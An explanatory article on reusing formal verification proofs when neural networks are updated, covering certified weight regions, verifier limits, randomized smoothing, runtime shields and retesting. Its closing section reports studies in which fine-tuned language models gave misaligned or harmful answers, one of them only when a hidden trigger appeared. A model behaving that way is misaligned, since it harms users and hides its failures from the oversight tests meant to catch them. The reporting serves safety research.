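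Even for quantization, the proofs leave a gap because they assume real-number arithmetic. When an update rounds weights to 16 bits and the deployed network also calculates in 16 bits, the relative rounding error in each operation is about as large as the relative change in the weights. Teuber and colleagues left quantized networks out of their tests because the available tools for comparing networks did not handle such errors rigorously.

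Further training makes closeness harder to prove. On a set of small networks that classify rice grains, tracking the difference gave median speedups of more than 100 times when the total weight change was small, but much smaller speedups as the change grew. The speedups were also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. In another test, Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from MNIST networks and then trained them further. VeryDiff proved closeness for 484 of 3,200 queries and found violations for 310. About three quarters were still undecided after two minutes each. Without tracking the difference, VeryDiff proved closeness for only 106.

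On the particle-physics networks, which were also trained further, 1,427 of the 1,600 queries had real violations. This was partly because the pruning was crude, as some of the networks had fallen from about 75% accuracy to below 40%. The method would probably have no advantage after retraining from scratch, which reassigns the units' roles.

A more basic problem is that developers may retrain a network in order to change its outputs. If they retrain it because it confuses two road signs, its outputs for those signs have to change, and a proof that they had stayed close to the old ones would show that the retraining had failed. The developers could try to prove closeness for all other images, but they would have to define precisely which images show the two signs, and nobody knows how to do that.

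A closeness proof also preserves the old network's mistakes. Suppose the old network wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" by a wide margin in a dangerous encounter that none of the ACAS Xu properties covers. Any new network close enough to the old one will make the same mistake, and the proof will succeed without revealing it. Teuber and colleagues state that they treat the old network, including its confidence, as trustworthy. Closeness can be an advantage when the old network has a long record of good service, because it also preserves good behaviour that nobody wrote into a specification.

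Over a series of updates, the allowed differences add up. If each version's outputs stay within 0.05 of the previous version's, a lead of 0.8 can shrink by 0.1 per update, so it is guaranteed to be at least 0.1 after seven updates but is no longer guaranteed after eight. Developers can avoid this by comparing every version with the one they originally verified, but the weight differences then tend to grow, which loosens the bounds. At some point they have to prove the property again to establish a new margin.

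## Certifying in advance the weights an update may reach

Methods that reuse search trees, templates or closeness bounds begin once the new weights exist. Developers can also do most of the computation beforehand by proving a property for a whole region of weights and then keeping every later version inside it. Interval networks certify a narrow band around the current weights, wide enough for a few tiny training steps. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) try to certify the largest region they can, so that a whole round of fine-tuning may fit inside it. Certifying in advance raises $C_0$ but leaves little search or checking for each later update, as long as the specification stays the same.

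### Locally invariant domains

Let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ be a penalty for the answer that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to input $x$, where $y$ is the correct answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected set $T$ of weight settings that contains the current weights and satisfies

$$\forall \theta' \in T:\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta,$$

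where $P$ is the distribution of the task's data. With $\delta = 0.1$, every version in $T$ has an accuracy of at least 90% on that distribution.

The guarantee holds for any update whose resulting weights lie in $T$, whatever algorithm and data produced them, even if an attacker chose the data. It doesn't cover the new task. A domain containing only the current weights is also valid but permits no update, so developers want $T$ to be large.

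The hand-worked network shows what such a region can look like, although its property concerns every input and not an average. Let its first output weight, so far fixed at 2, vary too, and call it $a$:

$$f(x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

The output is non-negative on all of $[0,1]$ exactly when $a \ge 0$ and $w \le 2a$. The safe settings form a wedge with a slanted edge, because a larger $a$ allows a larger $w$.

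Computing the largest region exactly is infeasible for a real network. Testing one setting of the weights on a dataset is easy, but a region contains infinitely many settings and its boundary can have almost any shape. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that even finding the overlap of two such regions is NP-hard when their shapes are arbitrary.

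### Enlarging a box and staying inside it

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider only simple shapes. A box gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. In the example, two boxes that fit inside the wedge are $a$ from 1.5 to 4 with $w$ from 0 to 3, and $a$ from 1 to 4 with $w$ from 0 to 2. Neither box contains the other, and both leave out $a = 3$, $w = 5$, which is safe because $5 \le 6$. A zonotope can follow the slanted edge more closely because several weights can share a noise term. The paper allows for both shapes but works out the details only for boxes.

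The method certifies a box using bound propagation with the usual roles reversed, so the inputs are fixed examples and the weights vary. For each example, it computes a range for every class's score. It counts the example as correct only if the lowest possible score of the right class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Every version in the box is guaranteed to classify at least that share of the examples correctly. The calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

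This bound can be too pessimistic even when the ranges are exact, because the method picks the worst weights separately for each example. Suppose the network misclassifies one example only when some weight is above 1.2, and another only when the same weight is below 0.8. No single version of the network misclassifies both, but the method counts two errors.

The search for a large box maximises

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\Big)$$

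over $\alpha$, the limits of the box. Here $|T(\alpha)|$ is the box's size, and $\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the worst penalty for an example according to the computed ranges. The multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the price of breaking the constraint. The method alternates between two steps, which is why such methods are called *primal-dual*. One step moves the limits to increase $L$. The other raises $\lambda$ if the average penalty exceeds $\delta$ and lowers it if there is room to spare. The box therefore grows while the constraint holds comfortably and retreats when the price gets too high.

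The number of correct answers gives no gradient to follow, so the search uses the network's average confidence in the right class instead. The search may also stop slightly outside the constraint. For both reasons, the method certifies the final box again using the real accuracy.

When a training step would move the weights outside the box, the method *projects* them back to the nearest point inside by replacing any weight beyond a limit with that limit. In the example, projecting onto the first box changes $a = 3$, $w = 5$ to $a = 3$, $w = 3$. The continual-learning tests project the weights during training so that later steps can adapt the other weights to the limits.

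### How a sequence of tasks uses up the room

When a network learns several tasks in succession, its weights must stay inside the certified region for each task learned so far. Suppose a weight equals 1.0 after the first task and has a certified interval from 0.4 to 1.6. Training on the second task moves it to 1.5, which is within the interval. The developers then certify an interval for the second task, say from 1.1 to 2.3. The weight must now lie in both intervals, between 1.1 and 1.6, so its allowed range has shrunk from 1.2 to 0.5. If the third task would work best with a weight of 0.8, projection sets it to 1.1.

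The overlap always contains the current weights, so it can't be empty, but it can become too narrow to be useful. Without the old data, it can never grow again. Developers who kept examples from earlier tasks can compute a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the tasks together. The new box may permit values that the old one excluded, because it can give some weights a wider range and others a narrower one.

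### InterContiNet and the price in accuracy

After training on a task, InterContiNet, the earlier method by Wołczyk and colleagues, gives each weight the widest interval that fits inside the previous one. It then shrinks the intervals until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. In one test the network got 95.3% of the first task right and the chosen share was 95%, so the guarantee for all later versions was $0.95 \times 95.3\% \approx 90.5\%$.

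The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after a network had learned five tasks of two classes each. In the "pair given" setting, the network is given the two classes to choose between. In the "two groups" setting, it sorts each task's new classes into the same two groups, such as odd and even digits. In the "all ten" setting, it chooses among all ten classes.

| Images | Setting | InterContiNet | Best method without guarantee | Training on everything at once |
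| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | pair given | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | two groups | 77.8 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | all ten | 40.7 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | pair given | 72.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | two groups | 69.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | all ten | 19.1 | 17.4 | 82.7 |

The guarantee did not reduce performance in the easiest MNIST setting, but reduced it by about 20 points in the corresponding CIFAR-10 setting. The best competitor there, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the network's outputs and does not constrain its weights. Weights can often change substantially without changing the answers, and a box rules out many of those changes.

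Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to avoid part of this loss by enlarging the box as far as the constraint allows, whereas InterContiNet accepts the first valid one it reaches. They also found InterContiNet numerically unstable, with intervals that tended to collapse. For two MNIST tasks, plain training took 16 seconds, their method 43 and InterContiNet 70. Finding the region took 13 seconds with their method and 52 with InterContiNet. Their method's remaining overhead was about 14 seconds, some of it from projection, so training inside a certified box also takes extra time.

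### Which weights moved in the tests

In the MNIST test of *Provably Safe Model Updates*, every weight could change, but the network was small, with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer. It learned five pairs of digits, one pair after another. Averaged over 100 runs, all the continual-learning methods kept their accuracy when the network was given the pair each digit belonged to. In the harder settings, accuracy fell with each new task, and the certified method was about as accurate as the uncertified ones. When it could store 15,000 old examples and recompute the box, it was more accurate at choosing among all ten digits than A-GEM, an established method that also replays old data.

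For CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the first pair of classes, then froze everything except the final classifier. In the two-groups setting, their method was consistently more accurate than the others, though its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below what the others actually achieved. Choosing among all ten classes remained very hard for every method.

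The fine-tuning tests used commercial and open embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and left their weights unchanged. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained one linear layer on top to recognise hate speech in a dataset called Jigsaw, certified a box for that layer, and updated it on each of five other hate-speech datasets. Accuracy on the new data sometimes fell slightly below the uncertified baseline and sometimes matched or exceeded it. A second test updated an English-trained sentiment classifier for other languages, with similar results. The paper plots the guarantees for all these tests but doesn't list their values, and describes them as non-trivial.

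In the hate speech comparison, the baseline always used the embedding model M2-BERT, so when a certified layer on top of a different model does better, the better embeddings may be the reason. More importantly, these tests certify changes to a small classifier applied to a language model's output and do not cover fine-tuning the language model itself.

### An average, with some chance of error

A locally invariant domain, as these tests use it, guarantees only average accuracy, whereas local robustness holds for every input in a set. If a network must classify at least 90% of patients correctly, it may get 100 in 1,000 wrong, and an update may change which 100. If 5% of the patients have a rare condition, the network could miss all of them and still score 95%. The hate-speech tests reduce this problem by measuring accuracy for each class and averaging the results, so a rare class counts as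 much as a common one. Even so, such a guarantee can't express a rule like "never output 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is straight ahead".

Nobody can compute the average over the whole distribution either, so the developers have to estimate it from $N$ examples. If the penalty lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \beta$ when the certified error on the examples is at most

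$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

For 99% confidence and 1,000 examples, the square root is 0.048, so the box must score at least 94.8% on the examples to guarantee 90% accuracy. With 10,000 examples, 91.5% is enough. With 200, even a perfect score guarantees only 89.3%. The paper's replay method draws 200 stored examples per task when it recomputes a box, so a strong final certificate would need a larger set.

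The inequality also requires examples that were not used to choose the box. The paper's theory assumes a held-out set, but its pseudocode uses the same dataset for training and for finding the box. A developer should do the final check on fresh data. InterContiNet's guarantee is even weaker, because it applies to the training examples and does not account for sampling error.

All of this assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the guarantee for images from the old one doesn't cover images from the new one, even if no weight has changed.

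### When the region is too small

In deep networks the computed ranges widen from layer to layer, so a small interval on an early weight can make the output range enormous. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to end up effectively frozen, with most of the room for change in the last layers. A box also has to be safe for every combination of weight values it permits. Making every weight in the 20-layer example 1% larger changed no label, but a box that permits this update also permits increasing only some of the weights, which may change labels.

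A large box may still be useless for the next task. In one run, the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the second task had appeared early. The box had probably grown mostly along weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights the new task needed stayed almost fixed. The method therefore saves boxes during the search and certifies each one. During training it can use the box closest to the proposed weights, or the one that gives the lowest loss on the current data.

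Freezing some weights can leave room for larger changes to the others. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 features, each of size 1, and may fall by at most 1 before the answer changes. A box that gives every weight the same range lets each move by 0.01. If 90 weights are frozen, the other ten can move by 0.1 each. An update that moves five of those ten by 0.1 fits only in the second box.

To choose which weights to free, developers can use *look-ahead data*, a small sample of what the next task will probably involve. In the paper's test, the network learned two pairs of digits in succession and had to choose among all the digits. Accuracy on the second pair was only 20% when the choice of box was unbiased. The next table gives the accuracy when the free weights were chosen from look-ahead data using synaptic intelligence, a measure of each weight's importance.

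| Weights frozen | 50% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the second pair | 37% | 53% | 67% | 73% | 65% | 39% | 7% |

A second importance measure gave almost the same results. Without look-ahead data, freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first task raised accuracy to 39%. The standard deviation between runs was 18 points for the best entry in the table and about 24 points without look-ahead data.

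Poor look-ahead data can't invalidate the guarantee, because the data affects only which box the method certifies. But developers have look-ahead data mainly for planned updates, such as adding support for another language. They probably won't have it when they retrain a network to fix a vulnerability nobody foresaw.

### Approving future changes to medical AI

US regulators also approve some updates in advance. Medical device makers normally need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

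The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the National Law Review, the agency issued it on August 18, 2025, following a version of December 2024. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains these parts in detail:

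- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states how often updates will happen and whether software will install them automatically.
- The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

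Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same patient population, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and most changes to its indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) are also unsuitable. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a September 2026 article by the insurer Medmarc, reports that new international guidance for medical software also assumes the intended use stays the same.

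If a planned change fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the protocol must prohibit releasing the change. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that departs from the protocol, will probably need a new submission, as will most changes to the plan. Minor changes that never required a submission don't belong in a plan, and the manufacturer documents them instead.

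FDA's policy does not require proof in advance that updates are safe, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite it as a reason to provide such proof. The FDA approves a procedure, and the manufacturer still tests every new version, so the checking cost $K$ remains. The tests should compare each version with both the original device and the most recent previous version, which helps catch a slow decline over many updates.

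A certified region could be useful for devices that update themselves. FDA suggests that their manufacturers define boundaries for automatic updates. A box of weights would be one such boundary, although the guidance doesn't mention it. The manufacturer would still need tests to show that an update improves the device. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

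## Networks too large to re-verify

Every method for reusing a proof needs an earlier proof, and nobody has one for a large language model. The results of the annual verification competition show roughly how large a network can be verified.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concern two tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks. A network's parameters are its weights and other trained numbers.

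| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | about 17 min | 20 of 21 |
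| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Size alone does not make a network hard to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winning verifier proved all of VGG-16's properties. Some of those properties let only a single pixel vary, which makes them easier to prove. The transformers are hard to verify even though their designers kept them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component with an easier one.

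Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That may be real progress, but false proofs are hard to detect on this benchmark because its designers removed the images for which an attack had found a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

Accurate networks can also take a long time to verify even when they are not large. In tests for one new benchmark, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Those timeouts alone took about 35 days of machine time, and repeating the tests after retraining would take that time again.

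Reusing search trees could help with many of the competition's problems. A baseline tool that never splits a problem into cases proved only 544 properties, so most of the winner's proofs probably needed a search. AI can also help build verifiers. Developers used the coding agent Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the second-place tool, in two months, and it settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

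Language models are much larger than anything in the competition. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Faster verifiers and re-verification that takes less compute would not be enough to verify models this large, because the bounds get too loose and nobody can write down the property to prove.

### Bounds that widen with depth

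*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives an example of how bounds get loose. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $z = y_1 + y_2$. The true range of $z$ is −2 to 2, because $z = 2x_1$. Interval arithmetic treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as independent, so it gives −4 to 4. If this pair of layers repeats, the overestimate doubles each time, and after 12 pairs the computed range is 4,096 times as wide as the true one.

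CROWN avoids this error, but it needs ranges for the inputs to each ReLU, and errors in those ranges can grow quickly. In the paper's tests, computing some of these ranges with interval arithmetic instead moved the final bounds of a four-layer network by up to 5.6 and those of a six-layer network by up to 792. Another of the paper's methods spreads the weights over several graphics processors and leaves the bounds exactly the same, so more hardware can make room for a larger network without tightening its bounds.

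Attention heads in transformers, the architecture behind language models, add another difficulty. A head compares a vector for the current token (a word or part of a word) with a vector for each token it can attend to, and uses the results to set how much it takes from each. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case for a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the tokens can vary within boxes (a separate range for each coordinate). The problem is hard because the head multiplies two vectors that both vary. If the current token is fixed, the worst case is easy to compute.

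Ataei also shows why bounding one operation at a time gives such loose bounds. Suppose 768 numbers may change by a total Euclidean distance of $\rho$, and the network adds up the squares of the changes. The sum is at most $\rho^2$. But any single change could be as large as $\rho$, so a method that treats the squares separately must allow $\rho^2$ for each, which gives a bound of $768\rho^2$, 768 times too large. A very similar sum occurs in the layers that rescale values in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, where the factor is 767.

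Ataei's method bounds a whole attention head at once, and its bounds on GPT-2 small were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. But when each token vector could move by 1% of its length, the median error was still 13.5% of the range over which the head's output actually moved. GPT-2 small has 144 heads as well as other layers, and a proof about the model's answers would have to propagate the errors through all of them.

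### No specification for an open-ended answer

Even if a verifier could compute exact bounds for a language model, the model's developers would still have to specify what they want to prove. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. The same words may be harmless in a chemistry lesson and dangerous in another conversation. Automatic translation from ordinary language into formal specifications doesn't solve this yet. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the resulting formulas usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

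The specifications for the competition's sentence classifiers are instead built from variations of a sentence, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated the variations, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. The verifier then proves that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

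This proof covers the classifier but not the language model that computed the numbers. If developers update the language model, its numbers for the same sentences may fall outside the old boxes. The old proof is still correct because the classifier's weights haven't changed, but it may no longer cover those sentences. If it doesn't, the developers have to draw new boxes, which is part of the cost $R$ of revising the specification.

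### Certificates from running the network many times

*Randomized smoothing* avoids loose bounds because it never looks inside the network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states the definition as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

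where $f$ is the original network, $g$ is the smoothed classifier, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Suppose class $A$ wins with probability at least $p_A > 0.5$. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues then implies that $g$ gives the same answer for every input closer to $x$ than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A short shift leaves the old and new clouds largely overlapping, so class $A$ can't lose much probability, whatever $f$ does. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

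The true $p_A$ is unknown, so developers estimate it from samples and accept a small chance of error. If that chance is 0.1% and every sample gives class $A$, then 100 samples certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 certify 1.23, and 100,000 certify 1.91. Each sample requires running the network once. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system also has to add noise and take a vote.

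Samples taken from the old network do not by themselves certify the updated one. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse the old certificate in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* by estimating how often the two versions disagree on noisy copies of the same input. If they disagree with probability at most $\zeta$, class $A$ still has probability at least $p_A - \zeta$ in the new version.

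Suppose the old certificate gave $p_A \ge 0.9$, and the two versions agree on 1,000 noisy copies. If we allow another 0.1% chance of error, $\zeta$ is at most 0.007, so the new radius is $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.893) \approx 0.62$. If the developers start over with 1,000 samples and class $A$ wins 90% of them, they can certify a radius of only about 0.56. Comparing the versions is more efficient because a disagreement rate near zero takes fewer samples to estimate precisely than a win rate near 90%. Developers who stored the old noise and answers don't have to run the old network again.

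Ugare and colleagues achieved speedups of up to 4.1 times for quantized and pruned networks. For vision-language models, the 2023 paper on fast certification reports speedups of only 0.94 to 1.68 times for its own variant. The method is useful only while the old and new networks rarely disagree. If retraining changes the answer on 20% of the noisy copies of an input, a certificate with $p_A = 0.9$ shrinks to $p_A = 0.7$ and a radius of about 0.26, and certifying the new network from scratch will probably give a better one.

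BEAVER also works by running the model, but for language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It takes one prompt and an *oracle*, a program that checks whether a finished answer is acceptable. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER explores the possible answers from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.60 and the unacceptable ones 0.15, the remaining 0.25 is unexplored, so the chance of an acceptable answer must be between 0.60 and 0.85.

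These bounds contain no sampling error, but they hold for a single prompt and depend on the oracle being right. Wadhwa and colleagues extend them to a distribution of prompts by sampling from it. They tested for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for every model and task.

Retraining changes all the probabilities, which invalidates the old bounds. The oracle's verdicts remain valid because they depend only on the text of the answer. In principle, developers could keep the old answers with their verdicts, compute each answer's probability under the new model, and search further only if too much probability remains unexplored. As with IVAN's search tree, reusing a list of answers that suits the new model poorly could slow the search but could not make the result wrong.

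### Proofs based on an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works may let a verifier skip most of the computation needed to prove its accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests this idea on one-layer transformers that read a few numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes more computation than the paper's other proof methods.

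The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. A proof can check these steps separately. It must calculate how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one, and how strongly copying a number raises that number's score. These calculations involve pairs or triples of numbers, and there are only 262,144 triples.

A shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound, because it treats many inputs together and assumes the worst for all of them. Small weights that the explanation doesn't account for are a particular problem. Suppose 64 of them can each change a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, the total change is typically about 0.08, but a proof that ignores their signs has to allow for 0.64. In a larger network, such errors would build up through many layers, which Gross and colleagues name as a key obstacle.

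*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof as a program $V(\theta, E)$ that takes the weights $\theta$ and the explanation $E$ and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. After retraining, developers can run the same program with the new weights. If the explanation no longer fits, the bound drops, but it still never exceeds the true accuracy. The search for an explanation, which is a large part of $S$, has to be repeated only if the bound becomes too weak.

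On the toy task, the explanation still held after full retraining. Gross and colleagues applied their proof strategies to networks trained from 151 random seeds. This was possible because the explanation describes attention and copying rather than particular units, whose roles change from one training run to the next.

In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof took about a third of the time needed to check every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. So even when the task and architecture stayed the same, retraining often produced a network for which the proof gave a much weaker guarantee.

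Nobody has such a proof for a whole language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check explanations of parts of a GPT-2 model. It identifies the exact weights by a cryptographic hash, so its results must be rechecked when those weights change. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts simpler versions of transformer blocks and certifies how closely they match the originals, but it explicitly does not claim a guarantee for every input to a real language model.

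### A shield that does not depend on the weights

Developers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about a small program that controls what the network can do. Such a program is called a *runtime shield*. Suppose a network drives a car that must not exceed 50 km/h. At every control step, the network requests a change of speed $u$. The speedometer shows $m$, which is within 1 km/h of the true speed $v$, and a downhill road can add up to 1 km/h per step. The shield replaces the network's request with

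$$\min(u,\ 48 - m).$$

If the speedometer shows 45 km/h and the network outputs an increase of 6 km/h, the car speeds up by 3 km/h. A negative result means braking, and the brakes must be able to reduce the speed by at least 1 km/h per step.

The proof shows that a car at or below 50 km/h is still at or below 50 after the next step. If the brakes can deliver the change the shield asks for, the new speed is at most

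$$v + (48 - m) + 1 \le (m + 1) + (48 - m) + 1 = 50.$$

If the shield's command exceeds what the brakes can deliver, they apply their full force. This slows the car by at least 1 km/h, which cancels the effect of the hill, so a car that starts within the limit stays within it.

The network's weights appear nowhere in this argument. The request $u$ can be any number, so developers can retrain the network or replace it with another one, and the proof still holds. (A certified weight region, by contrast, protects only updates that stay inside it.) Other changes do break the proof:

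| Change | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Speedometer error rises to 2 km/h | the car reaches 51 km/h |
| A steeper road adds 3 km/h per step | the car reaches 52 km/h |
| Wet brakes take off only 0.5 km/h per step | the car reaches 50.5 km/h |
| The network gets a second output that controls the motor directly | the shield no longer limits the speed |
| The limit drops to 30 km/h | a car already doing 50 needs time to slow down |

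Engineers can repair the proof for the less accurate speedometer by changing 48 to 47, but the direct motor control needs a new design. Retraining often comes with changes like these, for example when developers train a network for a new sensor or give an AI agent another tool, so they have to check that the interface stayed the same.

The shield's guarantee is also narrow. It doesn't stop the car from hitting a wall at 40 km/h, and a retrained network may drive so badly that the shield intervenes constantly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that runtime monitoring is the only approach in its field with demonstrated use in production, and that monitoring's guarantees cover only one step or a few. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

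### A checker that accepts only proofs

A checker can play a similar role when the AI system's output can be proved correct. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate a formula meant to show that a controlled system will stay safe. The software accepts the formula only if automatic solvers or the proof assistant Lean can prove all the necessary conditions.

In one example, the system's state is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around $(2, 2)$. The language model proposed a control rule and the function $W = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside. Verification required proofs that the control rule respects its limits, that all starting points lie inside the circle, that the forbidden disc lies outside it, and that $W$ increases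 whenever the state is on the circle, so the state can't leave. Solvers proved the first three conditions but timed out on the last. An AI agent then proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

The software verified formulas for 81 of 105 such problems. Developers can retrain the language model without affecting these results, because the proofs don't mention it. A worse model would find fewer valid formulas, but the checker would still reject the invalid ones.

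The proofs do depend on the control rule and on the equations for how the system moves. The Lean proof shows that $W$ increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the circle. Since the gradient of $W$ has length 2 there, the proof still holds after any change in the equations that alters the state's velocity by less than 0.15. A larger change may require a new proof.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and an objection

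*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious version of this approach. An AI system would come with a *world model*, which describes how its actions affect the world, a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. Alessandro Abate worked on both this proposal and LLM2Cert.

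The work that has to be redone after retraining would depend on the design. If the proof is about the network itself, new weights require a new proof. If a checker requires a proof for every plan the system produces, retraining requires no new proof in advance, but the system has to supply one each time it acts. Either way, a change to the world model can invalidate every proof that relied on it.

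Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs will not soon give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof applies to a symbolic model. For threats that involve human bodies or whole societies, he doubts that anyone can build an accurate enough model or collect enough data about the starting conditions.

The objection is strong against guarantees as broad as "this system will not harm people". It is much weaker against the speed limit, whose world model consists of three numbers that engineers can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that good world models are hard to build, and they expect AI to help. But the broader the world model, the more often people will need to correct or update it. A system with a broad guarantee might need few new proofs because of retraining but many because the world has changed.

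### Testing again after each update

Without a proof, developers of large language models repeat their tests on each new version. They run it on sets of questions, have people or other models try to provoke harmful answers, and compare the results with the old version's. If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate for such prompts is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 3,000 harmful answers per million prompts. The new version needs its own runs because the old version's results don't bound the new one's failure rate.

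Developers can't skip retesting just because an update looks harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even training on ordinary, harmless instructions made chat models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not mention. The fine-tuned model gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the insecure code in the training data was explicitly requested for a class. Another version gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

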